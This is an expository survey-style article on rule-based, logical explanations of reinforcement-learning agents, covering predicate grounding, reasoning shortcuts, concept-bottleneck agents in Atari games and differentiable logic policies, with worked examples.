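# Logical explanations of reinforcement-learning agents from compositional policies and domain knowledge

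## What a logical explanation of a learning agent is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. The agent may steer a robot, play a video game or time traffic lights. Usually a neural network picks the actions. It takes in an observation, often an image, and outputs a score for each available action. People can't read the reason for a choice from the network's weights. A logical explanation gives the reason as a rule that uses human concepts, such as "fetch the key if you are not holding it". Some researchers build the agent from such rules, often with named skills that the rules use. Others train a network first and then extract rules from it.

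Either way, people have to supply the concepts beforehand, and sometimes the rules or the structure of the task as well. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, blame the neglect of this domain knowledge for many of reinforcement learning's problems, including its need for large amounts of data, its poor transfer to new tasks and its opacity. In their example, an agent has learned to deliver both coffee and mail to an office, and now has to deliver coffee or mail. An agent that learned the errand as a single behaviour has no obvious way to reuse it. If it learned "coffee to the office" and "mail to the office" separately, it can recombine them, and an explanation can refer to each by name.

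### The task and its values

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything that matters for what comes next.

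Suppose an agent moves on a 5-by-5 grid that contains a key, a locked door and a goal square directly behind the door. The door opens if the agent has the key. The agent can turn left, turn right, step forward, or pick up what is in front of it. Each forward step has a 1 in 5 chance of failing, which leaves the agent where it was. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and everything else earns 0. The state consists of the agent's row, column and heading, and whether it has the key, so there are at most 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 states. The process would not be Markov if the state left out the key, because position and heading alone do not determine whether the door will open.

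A policy $\pi$ is the function by which the agent chooses. It gives either one action for each state, $\pi(s) = a$, or a probability for each action, $\pi(a \mid s)$. The other basic quantities measure how well a policy does:

- The return is the sum of rewards from time $t$ onward, with later rewards discounted: $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$
- The value of a state is the return to expect from starting there and following the policy: $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0 \mid s_0 = s]$.
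- The action value fixes the first action as well and follows the policy from then on: $Q_\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0 \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a]$.
- The advantage is the gain or loss from taking that action once instead of following the policy: $\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(s, a) = Q_\pi(s, a) - V_\pi(s)$.

Suppose the agent on the grid holds the key, the goal is straight ahead, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A step forward succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. One square from the goal, $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, so the value is about 0.98. Two squares from the goal, the value is about 0.86. If the agent tries to pick up a nonexistent object at that distance, it is in the same state one step later, so the action is worth 0.9 × 0.86, or about 0.77. The action's advantage is therefore 0.77 − 0.86, or about −0.09.

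The discount is one way to encourage an agent to finish quickly. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets it as a chance of $1 - \gamma$ that the interaction ends at the next step. Rewards can also encourage speed. The 5-by-5 grid in *Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic Decision Transformer* (2025) also has a key, a door and moves that fail at a set rate, but there each step gives a reward of $-0.1$ and the goal gives 1, so an agent that needs more than ten steps ends with a negative total. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use DoorKey, a deterministic key-and-door grid where the reward for finishing falls from 1 towards 0.1 as the number of steps approaches the limit. The same written policy can have quite different returns under these schemes.

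### Predicates, rules and rule lists

A sensible policy for the slippery grid fits in three lines:

```
1. pick_up    :- facing(key), not holding(key)
2. go_to(key) :- not holding(key)
3. otherwise go_to(door)
```

`facing` and `holding` are predicates, which are named properties or relations that are true or false in a given state. `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The action on the left is the head of the rule, and the conditions on the right are its body. `pick_up` is a single action, whereas `go_to(key)` and `go_to(door)` are skills, which are small policies that each take many steps. `go_to(door)` moves the agent through the door to the goal.

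The three lines form a rule list, so the first rule whose conditions hold determines the action. Rule 2 doesn't need a condition about facing the key, because the agent reaches it only when rule 1 has failed. If the two rules were swapped, the agent would walk up to the key and stay there forever, since `go_to(key)` would apply in every state where `pick_up` would. A full explanation of one decision therefore has to include the earlier rules that failed as well as the one that fired.

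Published rules usually contain variables, so that one rule covers many objects. Veronese and colleagues give this one for DoorKey, where the key has to match the door's colour:

```
pickup(X) :- key(X), door(Y), samecolor(X, Y)
```

X and Y stand for any objects that fit. In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Luo (2019) call a predicate followed by its arguments an atom, and an atom with no variables, such as `door(d1)`, a ground atom or fact. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a version of the pickup rule that adds the condition `notCarrying`, and credits this version to Hazra and De Raedt's *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It is common to write negation into a predicate's name this way. Datalog, the logic language that Jiang and Luo use, has no "not", so for a task with stacked blocks they have to supply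 `top(X)` as a separate predicate instead of defining it as "no block lies on X".

In Veronese and colleagues' DoorKey environment, the agent can pick up the key only when standing in front of it, but neither version of the pickup rule includes this condition. An agent that followed the rule as its complete policy would try to pick up a key from across the room. Veronese and colleagues use the rule as a hint to a neural agent during training, attach a confidence level to it, and report that their method still works when rules are imperfect.

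Facts can also be true to a degree. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) describes a game state as a list of facts with a probability for each, such as 0.8 that object 1 is the agent, 0.6 that object 2 is an enemy, and 0.3 that the two are close together. Its rules look much like the ones above, and one amounts to "go right if you have no key and the key is on your right". But the rules have trained weights, and several can contribute to the probability of the same action, so the first matching rule doesn't decide the action by itself.

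Writing a policy as rules does not by itself explain much. Murphy notes that every finite Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. An optimal rule list for the key-and-door grid must therefore exist, with one rule for each of the 200 states, naming the square, the heading and whether the agent has the key. That list is logical, but it explains about as much as a lookup table. The three-line list is worth having because it is short and is written in words people already use, and a rule list can be logical without having either property.

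### Rules that act and rules that describe

If an agent chooses its actions by running the three-line list, the list is an explanation of the agent. One can also fit a rule list to the actions a trained network takes in many states. The two lists can be identical, but in the second case the network still chooses the actions and the rules are a model of it. Surveys call the first kind of explanation intrinsic, or built-in, and the second post-hoc, or after the fact.

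Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers and counts 54 that learn a readable policy directly. Of these, 20 use a hierarchy of skills, 12 use rules and 10 use decision trees, which can be rewritten as sets of rules with one rule for each path from root to leaf. Among the papers that fit a readable imitation to an opaque policy, 17 use trees and only 2 use rules. "Logical policy" therefore mostly refers to a policy trained as rules, while researchers who extract a policy from a network mostly extract trees. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other, and Saulières points out that the field has no agreed classification for separating the two.

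An explanation can cover a whole policy or a single decision. A rule list describes the policy in every state the agent might meet, and Saulières classifies readable policies as explanations of policies. "It went for the key because it was not holding it and not facing it" explains one decision in one state. Such an explanation is easy to get from a rule list, but harder when rules have weights and facts have probabilities. Delfosse and colleagues distinguish an interpretable policy, which people can read as a set of rules, from an explainable one, which also shows how much each input mattered to a given choice. They compute each input's importance from gradients, which measure how strongly the action's score responds to a small change in each fact. A more demanding kind of explanation is a sufficient reason, a smallest set of facts that fixes the action whatever the other facts are.

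The gradient technique is better known from images, where it produces a heat map, a picture of the screen with the influential pixels coloured in. A heat map explains one decision and needs no predicates, so researchers can apply it to almost any image-based network, but it leaves out most of the reason for the decision. If the coloured patch sits on the key, the agent might be heading for the key because it lacks one, steering around it because it already has one, or using it as a landmark on the way to the door. Heat maps are even worse at showing conditions about absence. If nothing on the screen marks an empty hand, there are no pixels to colour for `not holding(key)`. Delfosse and colleagues apply the attribution to named facts instead of pixels. This identifies which facts mattered, but the result is still a set of importance scores for one state and gives no condition that carries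 over to the next.

The heat map has the advantage of starting from the network's actual input, whereas a rule starts from predicates that someone chose and some procedure computed. If the choice or the computation is faulty, the rule can be easy to read and still be wrong.

### A short history

The idea dates from around 2000. In *Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Dzeroski, De Raedt and Driessens (2001) described states by objects and relations so that what an agent learned for one goal could be used for another. Jiang and Luo credit them with introducing first-order logic, the logic of predicates and variables, to reinforcement learning proper, where the agent does not know the transition probabilities or rewards in advance. The method learned rules for moving blocks but scaled badly, and its symbolic operations did not fit the gradient-based training that later made neural networks successful.

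Interest returned in 2018 and 2019. Saulières lists Verma and colleagues, who approximated trained policies with programs in 2018, and Bastani and colleagues, who used decision trees that same year. In 2019, Lyu and colleagues used a symbolic planner to order a set of named actions and trained a low-level policy for each. Jiang and Luo made the logic trainable that year. They attached a weight to every candidate rule and wrote the deduction so that a small change in a weight produces a small, computable change in the action probabilities. This let them train the rules by policy gradient, as one would train a network. Hazra and De Raedt, and Delfosse and colleagues, both extended this work in 2023. Delfosse and colleagues did so by using a trained network to pick out promising candidate rules. More recent work, such as *GRAIL* (2026), addresses how the agent acquires the concepts.

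### Four questions to put to a rule

A rule decides the action if the agent runs the rule list. If someone fitted the list to a network, the rule is a prediction about what the network will do. If the rule only guided training, as in the DoorKey experiments of Veronese and colleagues, the action comes from a neural policy that may since have learned to act otherwise. The pickup rule reads the same in all three roles, so a reader can't tell from its text alone whether it decides the action.

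A reader can misunderstand a rule if its predicates don't mean what their names suggest. For example, a reader would take `facing(key)` to mean that the key is right in front of the agent. If the code or network behind the predicate makes it true whenever the key is anywhere ahead in the same row, rule 1 can fire three squares too early, and the agent then keeps trying to pick up a key that isn't there until the episode ends. A predicate's grounding, the mapping from observations to truth values, fixes its meaning, and readers of the rules don't see this mapping. Jiang and Luo consider it a strength that a learner can invent its own predicates, because people then have to supply less. Delfosse and colleagues object that invented predicates have no stated meaning and that a policy full of them is hard to read.

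*In which states does the explanation hold?* The three-line list covers all 200 states because it includes an "otherwise". An extracted rule is supported only by the states in which someone compared it with the network, and the network may behave quite differently on squares the agent seldom visited. In DoorKey, the agent also sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid, so a rule about the key can fire only when the key is in view. A reader who pictures the whole grid will expect the rule to fire in states where it cannot.

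Very little about outcomes follows from the rules alone. Suppose the agent is ten squares from the goal, with the key in hand and a clear path. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, its value is 0.39 if no steps slip, 0.30 if one in five slips, and 0.15 if one in two slips. Rule 3 gives the same action and the same reason in each case. Someone who asks why the agent went to the door may well want to know how likely it was to get there, or what it stood to lose by waiting. Those answers depend on the transition probabilities and the reward.

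Builders of expert systems, the rule-based advisers of early AI, met a version of this problem decades ago. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) recount that the first generation explained a decision by listing the inference rules that had led to it, and that users could not learn the system's goal or strategy from this list. They conclude that a reasoning system is hardly explainable just because it is symbolic.

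## How observations become concepts

An Atari game gives the agent a grid of coloured pixels. A rule such as "go right if you are left of a ladder" is not written in terms of pixels, so the system has to work out at every step whether the agent is left of a ladder. This is called grounding, and most systems do it in two stages. First, an object extractor turns the screen into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and perhaps a size or colour. Then a set of functions takes objects from the list and returns a truth value for each predicate.

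### From the screen to a list of facts

In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders between platforms to reach a child at the top, while monkeys get in the way. *GRAIL* gives this rule as an example:

```
go_right(O1) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, ladder), left_of(O1, O2)
```

The `type` facts come directly from the object list. The `left_of` value is calculated from two positions, and the rule receives only the result, such as 0.95.

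Other systems pass on measurements instead of truth values. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoBots, agents built around concept bottlenecks, which are layers of named quantities that all information must pass through before the agent acts. The first layer holds objects and their properties, and the second holds relations such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. A decision tree then picks the action. In the game Skiing, for example, one tree steers right because the signed horizontal distance from the player to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels, a comparison that acts as an unnamed predicate.

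The choice of relations matters more for a readable policy than for an opaque one. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relation layer, the trees did worse on six of nine games, while agents with a neural network in place of the tree did significantly worse on only one. A network can work out a distance from two positions, but each test in a decision tree compares a single number with a threshold. Some information also doesn't fit into a list of objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent has to find its way through a maze, but the positions of the ghosts and the player don't describe the walls.

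### Groundings written by hand

Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these functions by hand, and the same word needed different code in each game. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" has to mean left of it on the same platform, because the player can't use a ladder two floors up. In Seaquest, an underwater game about rescuing divers, "left of the diver" ignores depth. In Skiing, the player has to pass between two flags, so the function compares the player's position with the midpoint between them.

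A hand-written grounding is useful for explanation because a reader who doubts the meaning of `left_of` can look at the code. But someone has to write that code for every environment, and it has to start from quantities that a program can already read. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, point out that nearly all deep reinforcement learning with formal task languages relies on such functions, written against the simulator. These functions become hard to write when the agent has only a camera.

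### A learned grounding

GRAIL, from April 2026, replaces the hand-written functions with small neural networks. For each spatial predicate $p$, one network computes a truth value $v^p(d_x, d_y)$ between 0 and 1 from two offsets,

$$d_x=\frac{x_{\text{player}}-x_{\text{object}}}{W},\qquad d_y=\frac{y_{\text{player}}-y_{\text{object}}}{H}.$$

The network's two inputs measure how far the player is from the other object, horizontally and vertically, as fractions of the screen's width $W$ and height $H$. The network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and one output, with about 2,300 weights in total. Because it receives only the difference between the positions, moving both objects by the same amount doesn't change its output.

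The small input also makes the network easy to inspect. One can fix a ladder on the screen, try the player in every position, and colour each position by the network's output. The resulting picture shows the whole function, whereas for a network that takes millions of pixels as input, it would show only a tiny sample of the network's behaviour.

Reward alone could in principle train these networks, since the rules are differentiable and a change in a truth value changes the action probabilities. To keep the results close to ordinary meanings, GRAIL adds a hint from a language model. The model gets a description of the game and the task, and writes a short Python function $g^p$ for each predicate, with the same two inputs and an output between 0 and 1. During training, an alignment loss compares this generic version with the learned one on a 49-by-49 grid of offsets:

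$$L^{\mathrm{CA}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_e|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}_e}\frac{1}{49^2}\sum_{r,c}\mathrm{BCE}\left(g^p_{r,c},\,v^p_{r,c}\right)$$

$\mathcal{P}_e$ is the set of predicates to align, $r$ and $c$ run over the rows and columns of the grid, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy, $-g\log v-(1-g)\log(1-v)$. If the generic function gives 0.9 at some offset, a learned value of 0.9 costs 0.33 there and a learned value of 0.1 costs 2.08. The full training loss is

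$$L=L^{\mathrm{RL}}+\left(1-\gamma_{\mathrm{CA}}\frac{t}{T}\right)c_{\mathrm{CA}}\,L^{\mathrm{CA}}.$$

Here, $L^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, $t$ is the current training step out of $T$, and $c_{\mathrm{CA}}$ sets the strength of the hint. The parameter $\gamma_{\mathrm{CA}}$, which is unrelated to the discount factor, sets how fast the hint fades. The hint is gone by the end of training if $\gamma_{\mathrm{CA}}$ is 1 and never weakens if it is 0.

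GRAIL can't learn which rules are useful until their predicates have meanings, but the predicates get their learning signal only through the rules. It therefore first learns the concepts over 10 million steps in a simplified game with no enemies and rewards only for the main goals, keeping the rule weights fixed. It then freezes the concepts and trains for another 60 million steps in the full game, where the logic policy shares control with a neural one, a design taken from the earlier system BlendRL.

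The average returns in the simplified games were as follows.

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on pixels | 1045 | 453 |
| GPT-4o's concepts, unchanged | 1112 | 783 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet's concepts, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned concepts, no alignment | 1280 | 953 |
| Learned concepts, aligned to GPT-4o's | 3540 | 874 |
| Learned concepts, aligned to Claude's | 3625 | 981 |
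| Concepts written by experts | 3683 | 983 |

In Kangaroo, learning from reward alone scored 1280 and learning from the hint alone scored 910 or 1112, but combining them almost matched the experts. In Seaquest, reward alone did about as well as anything else, and alignment to GPT-4o's concepts lowered the average. The comparison with experts is a little loose, because the expert figures come from the earlier BlendRL paper and GRAIL reports its best result from four settings of $c_{\mathrm{CA}}$. Each average covers only three training runs, but the gap between 1280 and 3625 in Kangaroo is far larger than the spread between runs.

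In the full games, the agent with the highest return was not the one that completed the goal most often. In Kangaroo, the agent with concepts aligned to Claude's had the highest return, 8155, but reached the child only 0.79 times per episode, against 3.48 for the agent with hand-written concepts. In Seaquest, the agent with hand-written concepts had the highest return, 4706, but never rescued all six divers, while the agent with concepts aligned to GPT-4o's did so 1.05 times per episode.

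*GRAIL* suggests that the experts' concepts suit Kangaroo's goals better, but the rewards may also explain the result. Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys in Kangaroo earns more than climbing to the child, and that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor punching monkeys. In GRAIL's second training phase, finishing a level was worth 20 and any other reward was worth 1, so an agent could earn more by staying on the bottom floor if it could collect more than 20 small rewards there in the time a level takes. The neural part of the policy also started from scratch in this phase. Unlike the figures from the simplified games, these figures therefore don't isolate the effect of the concepts.

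### What the networks learned to call "left"

Pictures of the learned functions show what the hint lacked. GPT-4o's version of `left_of_ladder` covered nearly the full width of each floor, but in too thin a strip. Claude's covered nearly the full height of the screen, but fell off sharply with horizontal distance. After training, the functions formed horizontal bands that matched the platforms. In Skiing, the learned `left_of_flag` extended diagonally upwards from the flag, because a skier moving downhill has to steer before reaching it. Newer language models might write better first versions, but the layout of a particular game is hard to guess from a description.

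The skiing concept is useful, but it now means something like "left of the flag and above it, with time left to turn" rather than just "left". A reader who sees `left_of_flag` in an explanation won't know about the height and timing conditions. *GRAIL* reports that the number of goals in simplified Kangaroo rose as the learned concepts moved away from the language model's versions, and takes this as a sign that the agent was adapting the concepts to the game. That is probably right, but the number would also rise if the agent were turning `left_of` into whatever helped the rules score, and only the pictures can show which happened.

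Some of the pictures show errors. In Kangaroo, `left_of_ladder` and `right_of_ladder` sometimes fired for a ladder on a different platform. `on_ladder` was biased towards the top platform even when the ladder in question was lower down, probably because reaching the top earns a large reward. Such errors mostly appeared when $c_{\mathrm{CA}}$ was too low. An agent with the first error might walk right and report that it was left of a ladder that was actually a floor above and out of reach.

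GRAIL automates only part of the path from observations to concepts. A language model wrote the rules, people decided which predicates exist, and the object positions came from OCAtari, a tool that reads them from the game's memory. A badly wrong hint could also misdirect early training, and nobody has systematically tested how wrong a hint must be to do this.

### Wrong concepts, right outputs

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of how a system can perform well with wrong concepts. In one example, a car must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A network learns to recognise both from training data that records only whether the car should stop, so it may learn to report every pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops whenever it should, but when it stops for a pedestrian, the explanation cites a red light even if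 there is none. If someone later adds a rule that lets ambulances pass red lights in an emergency, an ambulance using this network will drive at pedestrians.

This is a reasoning shortcut. To define it, let $g$ be the list of true concept values in a situation and let $\alpha(g)$ be the list that the network reports. Let $\beta$ be the rules, which turn a list of values into an output. If the grounding is correct, $\alpha$ changes nothing. It is a reasoning shortcut if

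- $\alpha(g)\neq g$ for at least one $g$,
- some network that training could produce behaves like $\alpha$, and
- $\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)$ for every $g$ that occurs in the training data.

When each situation leads to one definite report, we can count the shortcuts by counting every possible $\alpha$ that satisfies the last condition and subtracting one for the correct grounding. The number grows quickly. Marconato and colleagues count 15 shortcuts for the exclusive or of two bits when all four combinations are in the data. If the same network has to process each bit separately, only one shortcut remains, which reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

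Their theory concerns systems that learn from labelled examples. It carries over to an agent if the output is the action. Take an agent on a single platform with one ladder and these rules:

```
1. go_right :- left_of(agent, ladder)
2. go_left  :- right_of(agent, ladder)
3. otherwise climb
```

| Where the agent is | True values of (left_of, right_of) | Swapped values | Action needed |
|---|---|---|---|
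| Left of the ladder | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | go_right |
| Right of the ladder | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | go_left |
| At the ladder | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | climb |

Suppose the network swaps "left" and "right". If the rules stay fixed, an agent to the left of the ladder walks further left and never climbs. Its return collapses, so the mistake shows up in the reward. But if training can also change the rules, it may produce `go_right :- right_of(agent, ladder)` and `go_left :- left_of(agent, ladder)`. The two errors then cancel, and the agent takes the correct action everywhere, but the explanation "it went right because it was right of the ladder" is false every time. If the new rules are $\beta'=\beta\circ\alpha^{-1}$, then $\beta'(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)$ for every $g$. The agent visits the same states with the same probabilities as one with the correct concepts, so its expected return is identical. Neither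 more data nor a different reward would reveal the error, as long as the reward depends only on states and actions.

In the example, the network can output any of four pairs of values in each of the three places, which makes $4^3=64$ possible groundings. With the rules fixed, two of them produce the right actions. One is correct, and in the other `right_of` is also true when the agent is on the left. There, `right_of` means "not at the ladder", but the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the error because rule 1 fires on the left before the agent gets to rule 2. If training can also choose the rules, any grounding that outputs a different pair in each place can produce the right actions. There are $4\times3\times2=24$ of these, and 23 are wrong.

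Marconato and colleagues use the term joint reasoning shortcuts for cases in which the rules and concepts are both wrong. Methods that learn their rules are thus more exposed to these shortcuts than methods with rules supplied by people. If a fixed rule sends the player right whenever `left_of` is true, completely swapping "left" and "right" would lower the reward. *GRAIL*'s warning that nothing in the learning process prevents such a swap is therefore too strong in that case. Fixed rules still allow partial errors that seldom affect the action, and the errors in Kangaroo were partial.

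### What reward can reveal about meaning

A high return is evidence that the concepts distinguish situations that need different actions. If the network output the same values on both sides of the ladder, no rules over those values could send the agent the right way from both. But a high return doesn't test distinctions that are irrelevant to the task, or show which name belongs to which situation. Marconato and colleagues trace this difference between distinguishing and naming to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 separated discrimination (giving different things different symbols) from identification (giving each thing the right symbol). Reward can teach discrimination, but identification has to come from another source.

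Reinforcement learning can leave a wrong grounding unpenalized more easily than learning from labels, because a label fixes the output while different actions can lead to the same return. If two routes to a key are equally short, a wrong grounding that sends the agent along the other route doesn't lower its return. A low return is also hard to interpret. The unaligned agent's return of 1280 in Kangaroo may reflect bad concepts, or rewards so rare that the agent had little to learn from.

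*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) studies an agent that knows its task but not what the words in it refer to. The agent sees images of a grid with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. It also has an automaton, a small diagram of stages that specifies the task using the names of these items. A network assigns each image a probability for every name. The automaton turns the sequence of probabilities into predicted rewards, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the rewards the agent receives. In one task, the agent has to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. The task treats the three alike, so all six ways of assigning the three names to them predict the same rewards.

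Umili and colleagues call shortcuts like these unremovable, because they depend only on the structure of the task and remain even with a complete set of observations. They also wrote an algorithm that lists such shortcuts, and Marconato and colleagues report that it found extremely many in task descriptions common in this field. The agents' performance on a single task didn't suffer, since the shortcuts only renamed things and never merged them. The shortcuts cause errors when the concepts are reused for another task. For example, an agent that swaps the pickaxe and the gem can do "fetch both, then go to the door" perfectly but will fail at "fetch the gem".

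### Ways to pin the meaning down

The direct remedy is to label the concepts. Li and colleagues start from a fixed set of recorded trajectories in which every state has labels such as "at a red object" or "at a triangle", and they train a classifier on these labels. After that, the agent receives no external reward. A person writes each new task as a reward machine, an automaton that gives rewards as the labelled conditions come true, and the agent uses the classifier to reward itself. In an image-based grid world and a simulated robotics task, agents learned behaviours that never appeared in the recordings, while methods that learned whole instructions end to end failed.

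Here the concepts get their meaning from the labels, so training on reward cannot change them. But the agent inherits every mistake the classifier makes, and it can earn reward by finding them. If the classifier mistakes a red circle for a red triangle, an agent trained to reach red triangles will be rewarded for going to the circle.

Labelling takes a lot of work, and a few labels may not be enough. Marconato and colleagues note that in the worst case people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and get the others wrong. When they compared remedies, labels removed all shortcuts in benchmarks with handwritten digits, abstract shapes and rendered objects, but not in one with real driving images. Another variant needs only a few labelled examples per concept, which it uses as prototypes to classify new inputs by similarity.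 It can work as well as full labelling if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal representation.

Training on several tasks with shared concepts can also help the agent tell those concepts apart. The pickaxe and the gem stop being interchangeable once the agent also has to do a task that needs only the gem. The additional task has to treat the concepts differently, however, as Marconato and colleagues show with a network that learns digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If the network also has to predict whether the first digit is larger, it can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. They recommend predicting the product instead and say that this leaves only the correct reading. But with just these two examples, the network can still swap 4 and 5, because sums and products both ignore order.

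Training on more tasks does not prevent a joint shortcut that only renames the concepts. If the agent learns its rules for each task, it can make the same swap of "left" and "right" in all of them. Ruling this out requires information that links the names to what they refer to, and weak supervision may be enough. The language models' concepts in GRAIL were poor definitions, with returns of 910 and 1112 in Kangaroo, but they assigned "left" to the correct side. An agent that starts from these concepts is unlikely to learn the reversed meanings.

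Methods that need no outside information mainly prevent different inputs from being merged into one concept. One can require, for example, that a second network be able to reconstruct the input from the concepts. Reconstruction fails if 3 and 5 both become "4", but it still succeeds if the two are consistently swapped, so that 3 is always "5" and 5 is always "3".

Even when no remedy is practical, one can find out which concepts to distrust. Marconato and colleagues describe a method, called bears, that trains five to ten concept networks to disagree about concepts while still predicting the right outputs. In the driving example, some networks mistake pedestrians for red lights and others do the reverse, but all agree about green lights. The disagreement shows which two concepts the training data doesn't settle, so people can focus their labelling on those.

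### The Pong agents that watched the wrong paddle

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. When Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of a SCoBot trained on the game, they found that the agent chose its moves mainly by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. It could do this because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on screen, so the opponent's paddle may well have been the more dependable guide.

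To test this, they made a version of Pong in which the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks, all trained on the normal game, dropped to the level of random play. Earlier heat maps of the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. The evidence is more direct for the SCoBots, because their tree contains the comparison between the paddles. The deep networks could have failed for other reasons, since a missing paddle also makes the image unlike anything in training.

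Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining fixed the problem. The new agents could play both versions, and learned to return steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching. On normal Pong, the average score was 17.2 before the change and 17.5 after it, so nobody could have found the problem from the score. Random play scores −20.7. Adding a reward for staying level with the ball also produced agents that didn't depend on the opponent.

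Every concept in the Pong agents' tree matched its name, so the agents did not have a reasoning shortcut in the sense defined above. The policy relied on "distance to the opponent", which worked only as long as the opponent kept following the ball. A concept layer is good at exposing this kind of mistake because the wrong concept appears in the tree under its own name. It would not have exposed a wrong grounding, because if the extractor had reported the opponent's paddle as "ball", the tree would have shown the agent following the ball and the error would have gone unnoticed.

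### When the extractor makes mistakes

SCoBots and GRAIL both got their objects from OCAtari, so their main results start from an almost perfect object list and leave out the step from pixels to objects. Some extractors find objects in the image itself. Delfosse and colleagues report that one of these, trained without labels, can replace OCAtari in a trained agent, though the agent then performs somewhat worse.

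They also simulated a worse extractor that missed objects with a probability of 5% and randomly shifted the positions of the rest, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Agents trained under these conditions did about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. But these agents chose their actions with a neural network, so the test doesn't show how well the readable version, a decision tree, handles the same noise. A network can average over several noisy inputs, whereas a tree changes its answer when one number crosses a threshold. If the errors in two positions are independent, the difference between the positions has a standard deviation of about 4 pixels. In Pong, that is more than the 3 pixels at each end of the paddle that produce the steep shots needed to win points.

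Real extractors also make systematic errors. An extractor that confuses two similar objects will do so every time they look alike, and an agent can learn to rely on the confusion.

Missed objects are a particular problem for predicates about absence. If the extractor overlooks a monkey, `close_by_monkey` is false, just as it is when no monkey is near. One of GRAIL's rules gives control to the logic policy when `nothing_around` is true. With a 5% miss rate per frame and independent misses, a monkey that stands next to the player for 20 frames has a 64% chance of being missed at least once. When that happens, the explanation of the agent's choice would be, incorrectly, that nothing was around.

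## Policies trained as rules, and rules supplied in training

A grounding supplies facts such as `left_of(player, ladder)`, which the agent must then turn into an action. Gradient training makes many tiny changes to a system's numbers in the direction that raises the return. This is awkward in ordinary logic, where a rule either fires or doesn't, because a tiny change usually has no effect on whether it fires. Differentiable logic avoids this problem by giving facts, rules and conclusions values between 0 and 1.

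### From soft facts to an action

These two rules tell the player in Kangaroo how to reach and climb a ladder:

```
up    :- on_ladder(player, ladder), same_floor(player, ladder)
right :- left_of(player, ladder), same_floor(player, ladder)
```

*BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) works through one step of reasoning with rules like these. Suppose the grounding gives 0.9 for `same_floor`, 0.3 for `on_ladder` and 0.8 for `left_of`. The system replaces "and" with multiplication, so the body of the `up` rule evaluates to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the body of the `right` rule evaluates to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. It then multiplies each result by the rule's weight, which training adjusts.

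Several rules may recommend the same action. The system merges their values $v_1, v_2, \dots$ with a soft maximum,

$$\tau\log\sum_k e^{v_k/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive number. For two rules worth 0.6 and 0.5, with $\tau$ at 0.1, the result is 0.63, a little above the larger value. The weaker rule keeps some influence, so training can still strengthen it.

A softmax turns the merged values into probabilities by raising $e$ to each value and dividing by the total. If both ladder rules have weight 1, the agent goes right with probability 0.61 and up with probability 0.39.

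Training changes the weights by policy gradient. A separate network, the critic, estimates the value $V$ of each state. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, the update for each rule weight $w$ is

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\eta\,\delta\,\frac{\partial\ln\pi(a\mid s)}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the agent went right, things turned out better than the critic expected by $\delta=0.5$, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The derivative for the `right` rule is 0.72 × (1 − 0.61) = 0.28, so its weight rises by 0.014. The weight of the `up` rule falls by 0.005. A rule whose body was worth 0 keeps its weight, because it had no part in the decision.

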